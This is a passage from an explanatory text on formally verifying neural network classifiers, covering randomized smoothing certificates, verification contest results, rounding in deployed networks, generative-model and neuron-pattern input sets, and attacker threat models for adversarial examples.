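where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below t. "Stop" still wins the vote while this exceeds one half, which is so whenever

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. No alteration within that distance, even one chosen by an attacker, changes the smoothed classifier's answer. This is a theorem that holds for any original classifier. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict how far a picture lies from the nearest error, but it was only an approximation for the networks they tested.

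A radius of 1.16 in total distance is small when spread across all the values in a picture. In a small colour picture of 3,072 values, it covers every change of up to about five of the 255 brightness steps per value. In a photograph of 150,528 values, it covers less than one step per value.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the engineer runs the old classifier on a number of noisy copies and works out a value that p almost certainly exceeds. If the classifier answers "stop" on all of 1,000 copies, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, because a lower p would produce that result less than once in 1,000 attempts. At σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of 1.23. Getting "stop" on all of 10,000 copies would raise the radius only to 1.60.

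The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random noise samples made p look higher than it is. If the estimate of p is right, the certificate covers the entire ball, not just 99.9% of it.

The method needs no access to the weights and works on networks far too large for branch and bound. However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to run its network on many noisy copies of each camera picture, and the vote over those copies only estimates the smoothed classifier's output. If noise easily changes the original classifier's answer, p is low and the certified radius is small. Raising σ enlarges the radius only if p does not fall too far.

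### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The 2026 contest shows fairly well what branch and bound can do. "Solved" in the table below means a tool proved the property or found a valid counterexample within the time limit.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Input set | Cases | Best share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of flight data | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | each pixel value within 1/255 | 200 | 61.5%, or 100% on an unchecked result |
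| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to anything from one pixel to all | 18 | 100% |

The first verification runs on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

The result for the vision transformers is harder to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, reported 123 (61.5%). The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every picture for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, and Ladner and colleagues repeat the designers' warning about this. Elsewhere in the contest, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as wrong or unsupported, and on a set of 200 cases with CIFAR-100 pictures, ACT solved 49 while α,β-CROWN solved 160. The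 61.5% figure is therefore safer to rely on. The designers had also removed the pictures that a simple method could prove, so neither tool's figure is the share of ordinary test pictures for which a proof exists. The transformers were also small, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters, and α,β-CROWN still settled all 18 cases. Some cases allow only one pixel to change, which probably fixes the sign of most neurons and leaves few for the verifier to split. The benchmark description doesn't give the size of the changes, so this result doesn't show that anyone can prove robustness to a noticeable change across a whole photograph.

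Six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify give a better sense of how much of a test set can be proved robust. Their developer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best network had a clean accuracy of 57.2%, and 35.5% of pictures were both correctly labelled and provably robust. The RobustBench leader's worst-case accuracy at the same perturbation limit is 73.71%, but that figure counts every picture on which the attacks failed. Some of the difference arises because networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate, and some is robustness that may be real but that nobody has proved.

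Time limits also leave uncertainty about a single network's worst-case accuracy. At 2/255, the verifier proved one of the six networks robust on 60.3% of the pictures and ran out of time on another 14.3%. If every other picture was mislabelled or had a counterexample, that network's worst-case accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

Verifiers did badly on the benchmark closest to the running example, a set of German road-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. No tool proved any of the 45 claims. The best tool found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remained open.

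Verifying at a single ε chosen in advance also doesn't show how close each picture is to failure. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead look for each picture's critical ε, the largest change for which the label provably stays correct. They run a verifier at several values of ε and use the results to narrow the range in which the critical value lies. This worked for simple classifiers of handwritten digits. For some of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 or German road signs, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results.

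Memory is another obstacle because the standard tools keep a network's weights and CROWN's formulas on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and produced bit-for-bit identical limits. During branch and bound, however, the slopes stored for each neuron used more memory than the weights. Bosman and colleagues write that verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

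### Regions of flight and balls around photographs

The 100% results for ACAS Xu and VGGNet16 come from proofs about very different kinds of input set. The five inputs to an ACAS Xu network describe an encounter between two aircraft, including their distance apart and the speed of each. A property covers a whole box of these states, so a proof applies to every encounter in the box, even if no one has recorded one like it. The cersyve benchmark goes further and covers the entire bounded state space of several control tasks with two to six inputs. Three tools settled all 12 of its cases, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

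Such coverage is practical when a network has few inputs. Halving the ranges of five inputs produces 32 boxes, while halving those of 3,072 inputs produces about 10⁹²⁵. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually split on neurons, and they start from a tiny set, a ball around one test picture. Filling the space of small colour pictures would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ balls of radius 1/255. Most of that space is noise, but the part that shows recognisable objects is still far larger than the 100 balls per network in the transformer benchmark.

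Describing the change in physical terms doesn't necessarily make the set larger. The MetaRoom benchmark asks whether a classifier keeps its answer when an indoor camera moves or turns slightly. Its designers give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 of a degree as examples of the limits. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 cases, yet a robot's camera moves much further than that between one picture and the next. (Other benchmarks define the set with a generative model, and whether a real attacker would stay inside a small ball is a separate dispute.)

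For 12 digit classifiers, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the critical ε values of training pictures and those of test pictures. An engineer could use that result to estimate how many new pictures from the same source would withstand a given change, but she would have proofs only for the pictures she tested. A proof about an ACAS Xu box covers every state in the box, so it doesn't require an estimate of which of those states will occur.

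### Rounding and the deployed network

The proofs about the two-input network assume exact arithmetic, but computers keep a limited number of digits. For example, a machine might keep three significant digits and round halves up. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.0051, the exact value of y is 2. The machine rounds h₁ from 1.0051 to 1.01 and h₂ from 0.9949 to 0.995, then rounds their sum from 2.005 to 2.01. Its output therefore violates the property y ≤ 2, even though the property holds in exact arithmetic.

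The order of the calculation also matters. On the same machine, (100 + 0.4) − 100 gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100, while (100 − 100) + 0.4 gives 0.4. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of pictures processed together. Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, which uses exact numbers, from the deployed one. They prove that a verifier can correctly bound the theoretical network's outputs but miss outputs that the deployed network may produce. Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this problem, because it only ensures that the bound holds for the exact result.

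Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the bad behaviour in at least one of them. This is strong evidence against trusting a proof about a network from a malicious supplier. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because they designed theirs to magnify rounding differences that would normally stay small. An engineer can allow for ordinary rounding by proving that a property holds with some margin. A verifier would have to follow the deployed network's exact precision and order of operations to cover it fully. This is possible if these never vary, but Szász and colleagues offer no tool for environments where they do.

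The contest used to allow a tolerance on counterexamples, also because of rounding. Suppose the claim about the two-input network is that y ≤ 1.5 when both inputs lie between −0.75 and 0.75. The claim is true, and y reaches 1.5 at (0.75, 0). If the judges let inputs fall outside the range by 0.0001, one tool could submit a correct proof while another submitted (0.7501, 0), where y = 1.5002, as a counterexample. Both would count as right. The 2026 rules ended the tolerance on inputs because it allowed such conflicts.

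The organisers now check each submitted counterexample with a fixed version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes verdicts in close cases reproducible but does not establish what another computer would calculate.

Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of ordinary programming mistakes. The organisers marked at least one answer as wrong or unsupported for eight of the 13 tools, including one answer from the winner, α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but tools usually report "true" without providing a proof that others can check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

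## Limiting the claim to realistic inputs

Most possible images are noise with no correct label, so a safety claim that covers every possible image is mostly about inputs no camera will produce.

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues argue that engineers should exclude noise images from verification. They treat a classifier's behaviour as undefined outside the tiny part of the input space for which its developers trained it, much as Goodfellow and Papernot treated a compiler's. On this view, a counterexample made of noise is a false report that wastes engineers' time.

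Such a counterexample can even show a network behaving well. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) used a verifier to check whether a classifier of handwritten digits is always confident when it labels a picture a 7. The verifier found a counterexample, a picture of noise that the classifier labelled 7 with low confidence. A classifier that must choose a digit can hardly do better with noise than choose one with low confidence.

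Requiring correct behaviour on every possible input can also make a useful system impossible to verify. Toledo and colleagues wrote 20 properties for a clothing classifier. One required it to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it picked "sneaker". This is sensible for pictures of shoes, but none of the three verifiers they tried could prove any of the 20 properties over all possible pictures.

Calling the output for noise "undefined" means that the developers promise nothing about it, but the network still returns a label. If a loose camera cable produces noise, the car will act on that label. Leaving noise out of the claim about the classifier is therefore reasonable only if another part of the car handles it.

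Realistic inputs are also hard to define. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) wanted to verify their networks on all "reasonable" inputs but could not define a reasonable input for a network that recognises handwritten digits. They settled for perturbation balls around test images, assuming that an image close to a valid one is also valid.

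Physics defines most of the set of realistic inputs for another of their networks, which predicts the motion of a pendulum from its horizontal position w, vertical position h and angular velocity. A real pendulum on a rod of length l always satisfies w² + h² = l², so anyone can check whether a position is possible, but there is no such equation for handwriting.

Balls are a poor substitute for the set that Qin and colleagues wanted. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) compared pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Any two pictures of the same digit differed in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification contest. In one case, the nearest training picture to a test picture of a 1 was much more than 0.2 away, but they found a misread picture only 0.2 from that training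 picture, which also showed a 1. A ball around the training picture large enough to include the test picture would also include the misread one, so no proof about a ball around that training picture could cover the test picture.

### Listed transformations

An engineer can reach beyond small balls by listing changes that a camera or its surroundings might make to a picture. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a tool called VeriVis on this idea. It takes a photograph x₀, a transformation T such as rotation, and a range C for the setting c, here the angle. The claim is

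for every c in C, P(f(T(x₀; c))) holds.

Rotating a picture of a sign by two degrees changes many pixels by far more than any ε in the contest, but the picture still plainly shows the same sign.

The range contains infinitely many angles, but a digital picture has whole-number pixel positions and brightness values, so many slightly different angles produce exactly the same rotated picture. For example, turning the picture by about 0.29 degrees moves a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre up or down by half a place, and any smaller turn is rounded away. VeriVis divides the range into intervals within which the picture stays the same and tests one angle from each, so if the network passes every test, the claim is proved for the whole range. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to two degrees either way, this takes at most 95,496 tests.

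The method needs no access to the network's weights, and the number of tests depends on the picture and the transformation, not the size of the network. Pei and colleagues could therefore apply it to large networks at a time when a leading verifier handled about 300 neurons. They checked twelve kinds of property on fifteen vision systems, including five commercial services and four models that steer cars. For a classifier, the top label for the changed picture had to be among the first k labels for the original. For a steering model, the angle had to stay within a fixed tolerance.

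On average, VeriVis verified 31.7% of the test pictures. It found thousands of violations among the rest, up to 64.8 times more than existing gradient-based searches. Training on the violations reduced their number by up to 60.2%. The networks were from 2017, and the results show whether a network kept its original answer, not whether that answer was correct.

The proof holds even if an attacker picks the angle. Pei and colleagues present their transformations as a more realistic account of what an attacker can do than assuming they can set each pixel freely.

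The main limitation is that each proof covers only the listed changes to one photograph. Combining changes multiplies the number of tests. If brightness may also shift by up to 50 steps either way, the 95,496 rotations become about 9.6 million pictures. The formulas for these changes also only approximate what a real camera records. When a camera tilts, new scenery enters at the corners of the picture, but a program that rotates a stored photograph has no image data to put there. Nobody has a formula for some realistic inputs, such as a faded sign half hidden by leaves.

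### A generative model in front of the network

If engineers can't write down how real pictures vary, they can train a generative model G on examples. The few numbers z that it turns into a picture are known as latent numbers. The engineer joins G to the classifier f, so that the output of one becomes the input of the other, and the verifier treats the pair as a single network. The claim becomes

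for every z in Z, P(f(G(z))) holds,

and the input set X consists of all the pictures G(z) that the model can produce from Z.

The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the effect. The claim that y is at most 1.5 is false if both inputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, because y = 2 at (1, 0). But suppose that in real data x₁ is always half of x₂. The generator G(z) = (z/2, z), with z between −1 and 1, produces exactly those inputs, and joining it to the network gives

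y = ReLU(1.5z) + ReLU(−0.5z).

If z is positive, only the first term counts and y is at most 1.5. If z is negative, only the second counts and y is at most 0.5. The claim is therefore true for realistic inputs, and a verifier can prove it with a single cut at z = 0.

Toledo and colleagues mostly used variational autoencoders (VAEs) as generators. A VAE has an encoder that compresses a picture into a few latent numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. Training also pushes the latent numbers towards a standard normal distribution. After training, the decoder alone serves as G, and Z contains every z whose numbers all lie between −c and c, for some chosen c.

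Their study involved seven tools and 93 generative models, but the full comparison of tools used only one of those models.

| Network under test | Generative models | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing classifier | 1 small VAE | 4 attacks and 3 verifiers |
| Clothing classifier | 90 VAEs of varying size | 1 attack |
| Drone controller | 1 VAE and 1 GAN | 1 attack |

The first VAE had to be tiny, with two latent numbers and 24 neurons in its hidden layer, so that every verifier could process it. The team ran each tool five times on each of the 20 properties, with and without the VAE, and allowed an hour per run. The tools generally found fewer counterexamples with the VAE. Projected gradient descent, the most successful attack, found 71 instead of 85, and DeepFool, another attack, found 56 instead of 74. The attacks returned pictures that looked like random noise without the VAE, but with it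 most counterexamples bore some resemblance to boots, trousers or sandals, and a few were easy to recognise.

The verifier nnenum also completed 25 proofs with the VAE. It had failed on many of the original problems because of a numerical error, so the smaller input set may not be the only reason for the improvement. But the other two verifiers had not proved anything over the full input space either.

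The drone controller turns a camera picture into a steering angle and a probability of collision. With more than 475,000 neurons, it was far too large for the verifiers, so the team ran only projected gradient descent on it. This part of the study therefore contains no proofs.

Even the small VAE had to be adjusted, because its last layer would normally use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, and only one of the three verifiers could handle anything except ReLU. The team therefore built an approximation out of ReLUs. A chapter of Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), from work with Haoze Wu, addresses this problem in order to certify networks against shifts that a generative model has learned from data. Their verifier encloses the sigmoid between straight lines, as CROWN does with ReLU, and tightens the lines when they are too loose to settle the claim.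 They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Support for such functions has since become more common, and the contest winner α,β-CROWN now accepts the sigmoid directly, according to Ladner and colleagues.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies the approach to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance from the centreline and the error in its heading. A conditional GAN takes those two numbers together with some latent numbers and returns a picture of the view from that position. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns by training a generator against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones.)

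This set is easier to interpret than one defined by latent numbers alone. An engineer can let the distance and heading error range over every value the aircraft should cope with, much like the boxes of flight states in the ACAS Xu proofs, and use the latent numbers only for the scene's appearance. She can also check the network over a series of pictures. Each steering command moves the aircraft, which changes the next picture and so the next command. The 2021 paper verifies this whole loop, which matters more to a pilot than whether the network responds well to any single picture.

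### What a generative model can miss

Toledo and colleagues describe what engineers need from any model of a system's surroundings. A model used to support a proof must produce every input that can really occur, though it may also produce others. If the model is used to support a counterexample, it may miss some real inputs but must not produce any that can't occur. Training a model on examples does not guarantee that it meets either requirement.

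Missing inputs are the more dangerous fault, because they let a false claim pass as proved. A model with few latent numbers misses nearly everything. The small VAE has two, so its pictures form a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. A real photograph of a sandal will almost never lie exactly on that sheet, so the 25 proofs, taken literally, cover hardly any real pictures.

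An input close to the sheet can still violate the claim. In the two-input example, the generator produces (0.5, 1), where y = 1.5. A real measurement might be (0.6, 1), only 0.1 away, where y = 1.6 violates the claim.

The engineer can thicken the set by including every input within some distance of a generated one. If x₁ may differ from x₂/2 by up to 0.1, y can reach 1.6, so she can prove only the slightly weaker claim that y ≤ 1.6. She then has to show that every real input lies inside the thickened set. She can measure how far her test pictures are from the nearest generated pictures, but she can't do this for pictures she hasn't collected. If nobody photographed signs in snow, the model probably won't generate such pictures, and the proof won't cover them.

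In the drone experiment, the attack's results depended on the choice of generative model. Without one, the attack refuted all ten properties in all five runs. With the VAE it found 28 violations across six properties, and with the GAN it found nine across two. An engineer who used only the GAN would have seen no violations of the other eight. Toledo and colleagues note that GANs are generally thought to produce sharp images but miss some of the real variety, while VAEs are thought to cover more of it with blurrier images. The attack may therefore have found fewer violations with the GAN because the GAN could not generate some views of the road.

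The range allowed for the latent numbers also affects how many counterexamples the attack finds. With one of the clothing VAEs, it found 25 when each latent number had to stay within 0.25 of zero, and 95 when the limit was 1.25. Toledo and colleagues write that a limit of five standard deviations covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but this figure is for a single latent number. The share falls as the number of latent numbers grows, because all of them must be within the limit. A limit of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of the distribution for one latent number but only about 25% for 512, the number in both drone models.

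The realism of generated pictures is also hard to measure. Toledo and colleagues trained a larger VAE on the same clothing pictures and scored each counterexample by how closely this second VAE could rebuild it. The median score was below 0.1 for counterexamples found without a generative model and above 0.6 for those found with one. However, counterexamples from the first VAE tended to score higher than genuine test pictures, and a measure of realism should not rank generated pictures above real ones. Plain, smooth pictures like those VAEs produce probably get higher scores. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that people could judge relevance in other ways, and they plan to ask users.

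VeriFlow avoids the thin sheet by using a flow, a generative model that works in both directions. It has as many latent numbers as the picture has pixels, so every picture corresponds to exactly one z. Its basic step divides the numbers into two groups, u and v, and adds to v an amount computed from u:

(u, v) → (u, v + m(u)).

Subtracting m(u) undoes the step. Because the step shifts points without stretching space, the most likely values of z become the most likely pictures. Abu Zaid and colleagues favour a distribution in which z becomes less likely as the sum of its absolute values grows. The most likely share q of all pictures is then

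X = { G(z) : |z₁| + … + |zₙ| ≤ r(q) },

where r(q) is the limit that the sum stays under with probability q. The set of permitted z has flat sides, which suits verifiers, and the engineer can choose q to decide how unusual a picture may be.

The experiments were small. Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank the digits to 10 by 10 pixels, trained a separate flow for each digit and set q to 1%. When they repeated the search for a low-confidence 7 inside this set, the verifier returned pictures that did look like 7s. They also searched for unusual digits that the classifier labelled with high confidence, and found oddly written ones. They proved a harder property, that the classifier labels everything in the set a 0, for only part of the 1% set. Marabou, the more exact of their two verifiers, slowed down quickly as the region grew. It reached its 200-second limit on a region where ERAN, which uses looser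 bounds, proved the property in 20 milliseconds.

By definition, a 1% set excludes 99% of the digits that the flow would generate. The engineer can raise q, but this makes the proof harder, and q still measures coverage of the flow's own distribution. A rare kind of handwriting to which the flow assigns almost no probability will fall outside even a 99% set, although people may write that way every day.

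*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the long series of approximations behind the proof about the taxiing aircraft. The camera takes colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values each, and the researchers reduced these to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 values. They trained a GAN to produce the small pictures, then replaced it with a simpler network that imitates it, because the verifier could not easily analyse the GAN. The joined network has about 500 neurons and four inputs (the position, the heading error and two latent numbers). The two latent numbers must represent every difference in light, weather and tyre marks between two views from the same spot. The proof is sound for the joined network, but it applies to the aircraft only to the extent that each replacement resembles what it replaced.

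### Patterns of neuron activity

Geng and colleagues define the set by which neurons are active in the network being verified. A ReLU neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. Pictures of the same digit tend to put many neurons in the same state, even when their pixels differ a lot.

To find the pattern for the digit 1, the team ran the network on all training pictures of a 1. The pattern lists a neuron as "on" if it was active for at least a share δ of these pictures, and as "off" if it was active for at most a share 1 − δ. All other neurons can be on or off. The input set is every possible picture that puts the listed neurons into their listed states. A verifier can handle this set easily because it no longer has to split on those neurons.

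With δ = 0.99, the team proved that the network labels every picture that follows the pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, 959 (84%) followed it, and none of the other 8,865 test pictures did. The balls around training pictures covered no test pictures. Lowering δ to 0.90 adds neurons to the pattern and makes it stricter, and only 126 of the 1,135 pictures still followed it. At δ = 1, 1,124 of them did, but so did eight pictures of other digits, and a verifier found counterexamples to the claim that the network labels every such picture as a 1.

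The method did less well on CIFAR-10. No usable pattern existed at δ = 1, so the team combined looser patterns with balls around seven images that the network was known to misclassify after small changes. With δ = 0.90 and changes of up to 0.12 per pixel value, they proved for three of the seven images only that the network would not assign one particular wrong label.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) enlarges the sets by removing neurons from the pattern, one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the claim. It illustrates the gain on a slice of ACAS Xu, where the region in which the network advises a weak left turn is simple enough to draw. Balls around three example states covered 4.23% of that region. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%, which still left about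 two thirds of the region uncovered. A formal proof was still impractical for VGG-19, a large image classifier.

These sets don't require a second network that might misrepresent the world, but they also include no independent test of whether an input is realistic. Any noise that produces the right neuron pattern belongs to the set for the digit 1, and the theorem guarantees that the network will label it a 1. The same is true of a 7 that an attacker has altered until it follows the pattern, so in that case the proof guarantees a mistake. Only the step from the pattern to the label is proved. The association between the pattern and real 1s was observed in 10,000 test pictures.

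### Rejecting inputs outside the set

An engineer with a proof for a set S of realistic inputs can place a guard before the classifier. The guard passes on inputs that appear to belong to S and hands control to a fallback for the rest, such as slowing the car and alerting the driver. Let A be the set of inputs that the guard accepts. If A ⊆ S, then the system is guaranteed, for every possible input, either to give an output that satisfies P or to use the fallback.

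But the condition A ⊆ S is itself a claim about every possible input:

for every x, if the guard accepts x, then x is in S.

The claim about the guard has to cover the noise and crafted pictures that the engineer left out of the claim about the classifier. If the guard is another trained network, an attacker can search for a picture that the guard accepts and the classifier misreads. Carlini and Wagner (2017), cited by Qin and colleagues, bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in this way. A guard that recognises ordinary faults, such as a blank frame from a broken camera, may still be useful, but it doesn't support a guarantee against an attacker who studies it.

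For some sets, the guard can check exactly whether an input belongs. For ACAS Xu, it compares five numbers with their permitted ranges. In the two-input example, it can reject any input where x₁ is more than 0.1 away from x₂/2, so no accepted input between −1 and 1 gives a y above 1.6. With VeriFlow, it can run the flow backwards to find the picture's z and add up the absolute values of z's entries. With a neuron pattern, it can read off the states of the neurons, which the network computes anyway. In each case, apart from rounding, A equals S, so an attacker cannot get an input from outside S past the guard.

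A VAE offers no such check, because almost no real picture belongs to the set of pictures it can generate. The engineer could replace each camera picture with the closest one from that set, so that the classifier receives only inputs that the proof covers. However, the closest generated picture to an unusual stop sign might show a yield sign, and the proof would not prevent the resulting mistake.

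The counts in Geng and colleagues' 2022 paper can be used to estimate how many ordinary inputs even an exact guard would reject. At δ = 0.99, 7,815 of the 10,000 MNIST test pictures follow the pattern for their own digit, 24 follow the pattern for a different digit, and 2,161 follow none. A guard that accepted only pictures that follow a pattern would therefore reject more than a fifth of these ordinary digits. It would also accept the 24, and if the patterns for all ten digits had proofs like the one for the digit 1, the network would be certain to mislabel all 24.

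The fallback has to be safe as well. A program that sorts letters can pass an unclear digit to a clerk, but a car at motorway speed can't safely stop every time it receives an unusual image. An attacker who cannot fool the classifier may instead trigger the fallback repeatedly.

### How engineers write the set down

Car engineers describe the permitted conditions in words and ranges, and call them an operational design domain. SAE International's standard J3016 (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, including the surroundings, location, time of day and road features. For the traffic-sign classifier, the domain might be paved public roads in one country, in daylight, at up to 80 kilometres per hour and without snow.

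Such a description restricts situations, while a verifier needs restrictions on pixel values, and a phrase such as "in daylight" fits countless pictures. The taxiing model shows one way to link the two. An engineer could write its ranges for position and heading into a domain, and the generative model turns them into pictures. The ranges can be exact, although the generative model's learned mapping from them to pictures is not.

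ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot handle the situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known to the developers and whether they are hazardous, and it asks developers to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Including unknown scenarios matters because no collection of examples is complete. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but leaves deliberate attacks to other rules.

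In aviation, the 2024 issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning defines one domain of operating conditions for the whole system and another for the part that contains the trained network. Separating them is useful because they can differ. For example, an aircraft may be cleared to taxi in rain even though its camera network was never trained on images of a wet runway, and the designers then need another component to take over.

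A domain of this kind excludes conditions such as snow or darkness, which a driver or sensor can recognise, but it still includes a dry road at noon where somebody has added a few carefully placed stickers to a sign.

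## Limiting the claim to inputs an attacker could supply

An engineer can't predict from photographs of ordinary signs whether somebody will put stickers on one. Security engineers start instead from a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They let the set X contain every input that this attacker could supply, even if it looks nothing like the training data.

The attacker's aim determines the property P. If she needs the car to read a stop sign as one particular speed limit, the attack is targeted, and P only has to rule out that answer. If any mistake will do, the attack is untargeted, and P has to require the correct label. Her abilities determine X, the set of inputs the claim covers. Her knowledge of the network doesn't appear in the claim, because a proof for every x in X doesn't depend on how well she can search for a failure.

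When no proof exists, engineers have to judge how likely an attacker is to find a counterexample, which depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times.

### Five kinds of attacker

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers into five kinds by what they can do to an input. Two kinds receive an ordinary input at random and have to alter it. The other three can make an input from scratch.

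| What the attacker may supply | Starting point | Limit on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | a random ordinary input | nobody can tell it from the original | a photograph with invisible pixel changes (no real case found) |
| Content-preserving change | a random ordinary input | the content must survive | a pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | free choice | a person must take it for a real input | an advertisement that gives a voice assistant a command |
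| Content-constrained input | free choice | it must contain or do a certain thing | malware that must still work |
| Unconstrained input | free choice | none | whatever a thief shows to a stolen phone's camera |

A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view match without being detected by software that compares streams with copyrighted ones. His viewers also want the stream to evade detection, so he can alter the video in obvious ways as long as the match remains enjoyable. Pirates have cropped films and refilmed television screens for this purpose. Cropping changes nearly every pixel value, so a small perturbation ball around the original frames would contain none of these attacks.

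In the voice assistant example, a voicemail or television advertisement carries a hidden order to unlock a door or buy something, while someone in the room hears nothing odd. Researchers have made noises that people could not understand but devices obeyed, and later made altered speech that was 99% similar to an ordinary recording. Whether the noise or the altered speech would make a listener more suspicious depends on the room. Gilmer and colleagues admit that the example must also assume the device does not confirm the order aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken reply probably doesn't mind a strange noise either, in which case her choice of sound is unconstrained.

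Malware authors can write any program that delivers their payload. In practice they rewrite code freely, and some already encrypt the payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it. Two published defences assumed instead that the attacker takes a randomly chosen malicious program and changes only a few of the features the detector examines. The set of all programs that do a given kind of harm is well defined, but no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether it is in that set.

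For the thief with the stolen phone, the claim must again cover every possible input. Noise was a problem for the traffic-sign classifier because it has no correct label, but a face lock should respond to noise by staying locked. Covering every input is therefore a sensible requirement for some systems, though it can be impossible to meet. If a mask produces exactly the same camera picture as the owner's face, no classifier can accept one and refuse the other. The iPhone X also measures the depth of the face, so a flat photograph and a head give its network different inputs.

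### Attackers who don't need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues drew up these categories to criticise research on defences. Well over fifty recent papers had assumed that the attacker receives a random example and may change it by at most ε. Of the five categories, the indistinguishable change is closest to this assumption, and it is the only one for which the team could not find a real product or service that somebody would attack that way. A subtle change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but if none works, she can make an obvious change or start from another input.

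Papers on defences often justified their work with the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. The attacker could more easily knock the sign over, put a bag on it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The wind also knocks signs over, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs on them. A car's designers therefore need a control system that copes with missing and misleading signs, regardless of what they prove about the classifier.

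The licence-plate story has a similar weakness. A driver might alter his plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph, and whoever wrongly receives the ticket can contest it. A spray that overexposes any photograph of the plate would defeat both the software and the reviewer.

The ball also poorly describes the changes people fail to notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a viewer, but for most photographs it changes the pixel values a lot. If ε is raised until the ball includes the shifted picture, the ball also includes pictures that look plainly different from the original.

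Another questionable assumption is that the attacker can't choose the original. Worst-case accuracy is an average over random test pictures, but an attacker who may pick her own starting picture will pick one whose ball contains an error. Her input set is the union of the balls around all the pictures she can get,

X = ⋃ { x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε }, taken over every available x₀,

and one vulnerable picture refutes a claim about that union.

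Gilmer and colleagues describe an even simpler method, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures unchanged until the model gets one wrong. The average CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 8/255 group mislabels 12.5% of clean pictures, so the attacker would need about eight attempts. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers clean accuracy.

The team also attacked the best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time. Its developers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it under that rule. The team left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits remained legible. In a second attack, the team drew a line across the picture in a random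 direction. They did not use the weights or the training data, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

### Why researchers still test small changes

An attacker who can crop a film can also alter its pixels invisibly, so the inputs she could supply usually include the small changes in the ball. A counterexample in the ball then refutes the larger claim, and searching there first takes little effort. Finding none proves little, as the experiment with the backgrounds showed. But someone with a can of paint can't set each pixel of a camera picture separately, so she may be unable to produce a counterexample found in the ball.

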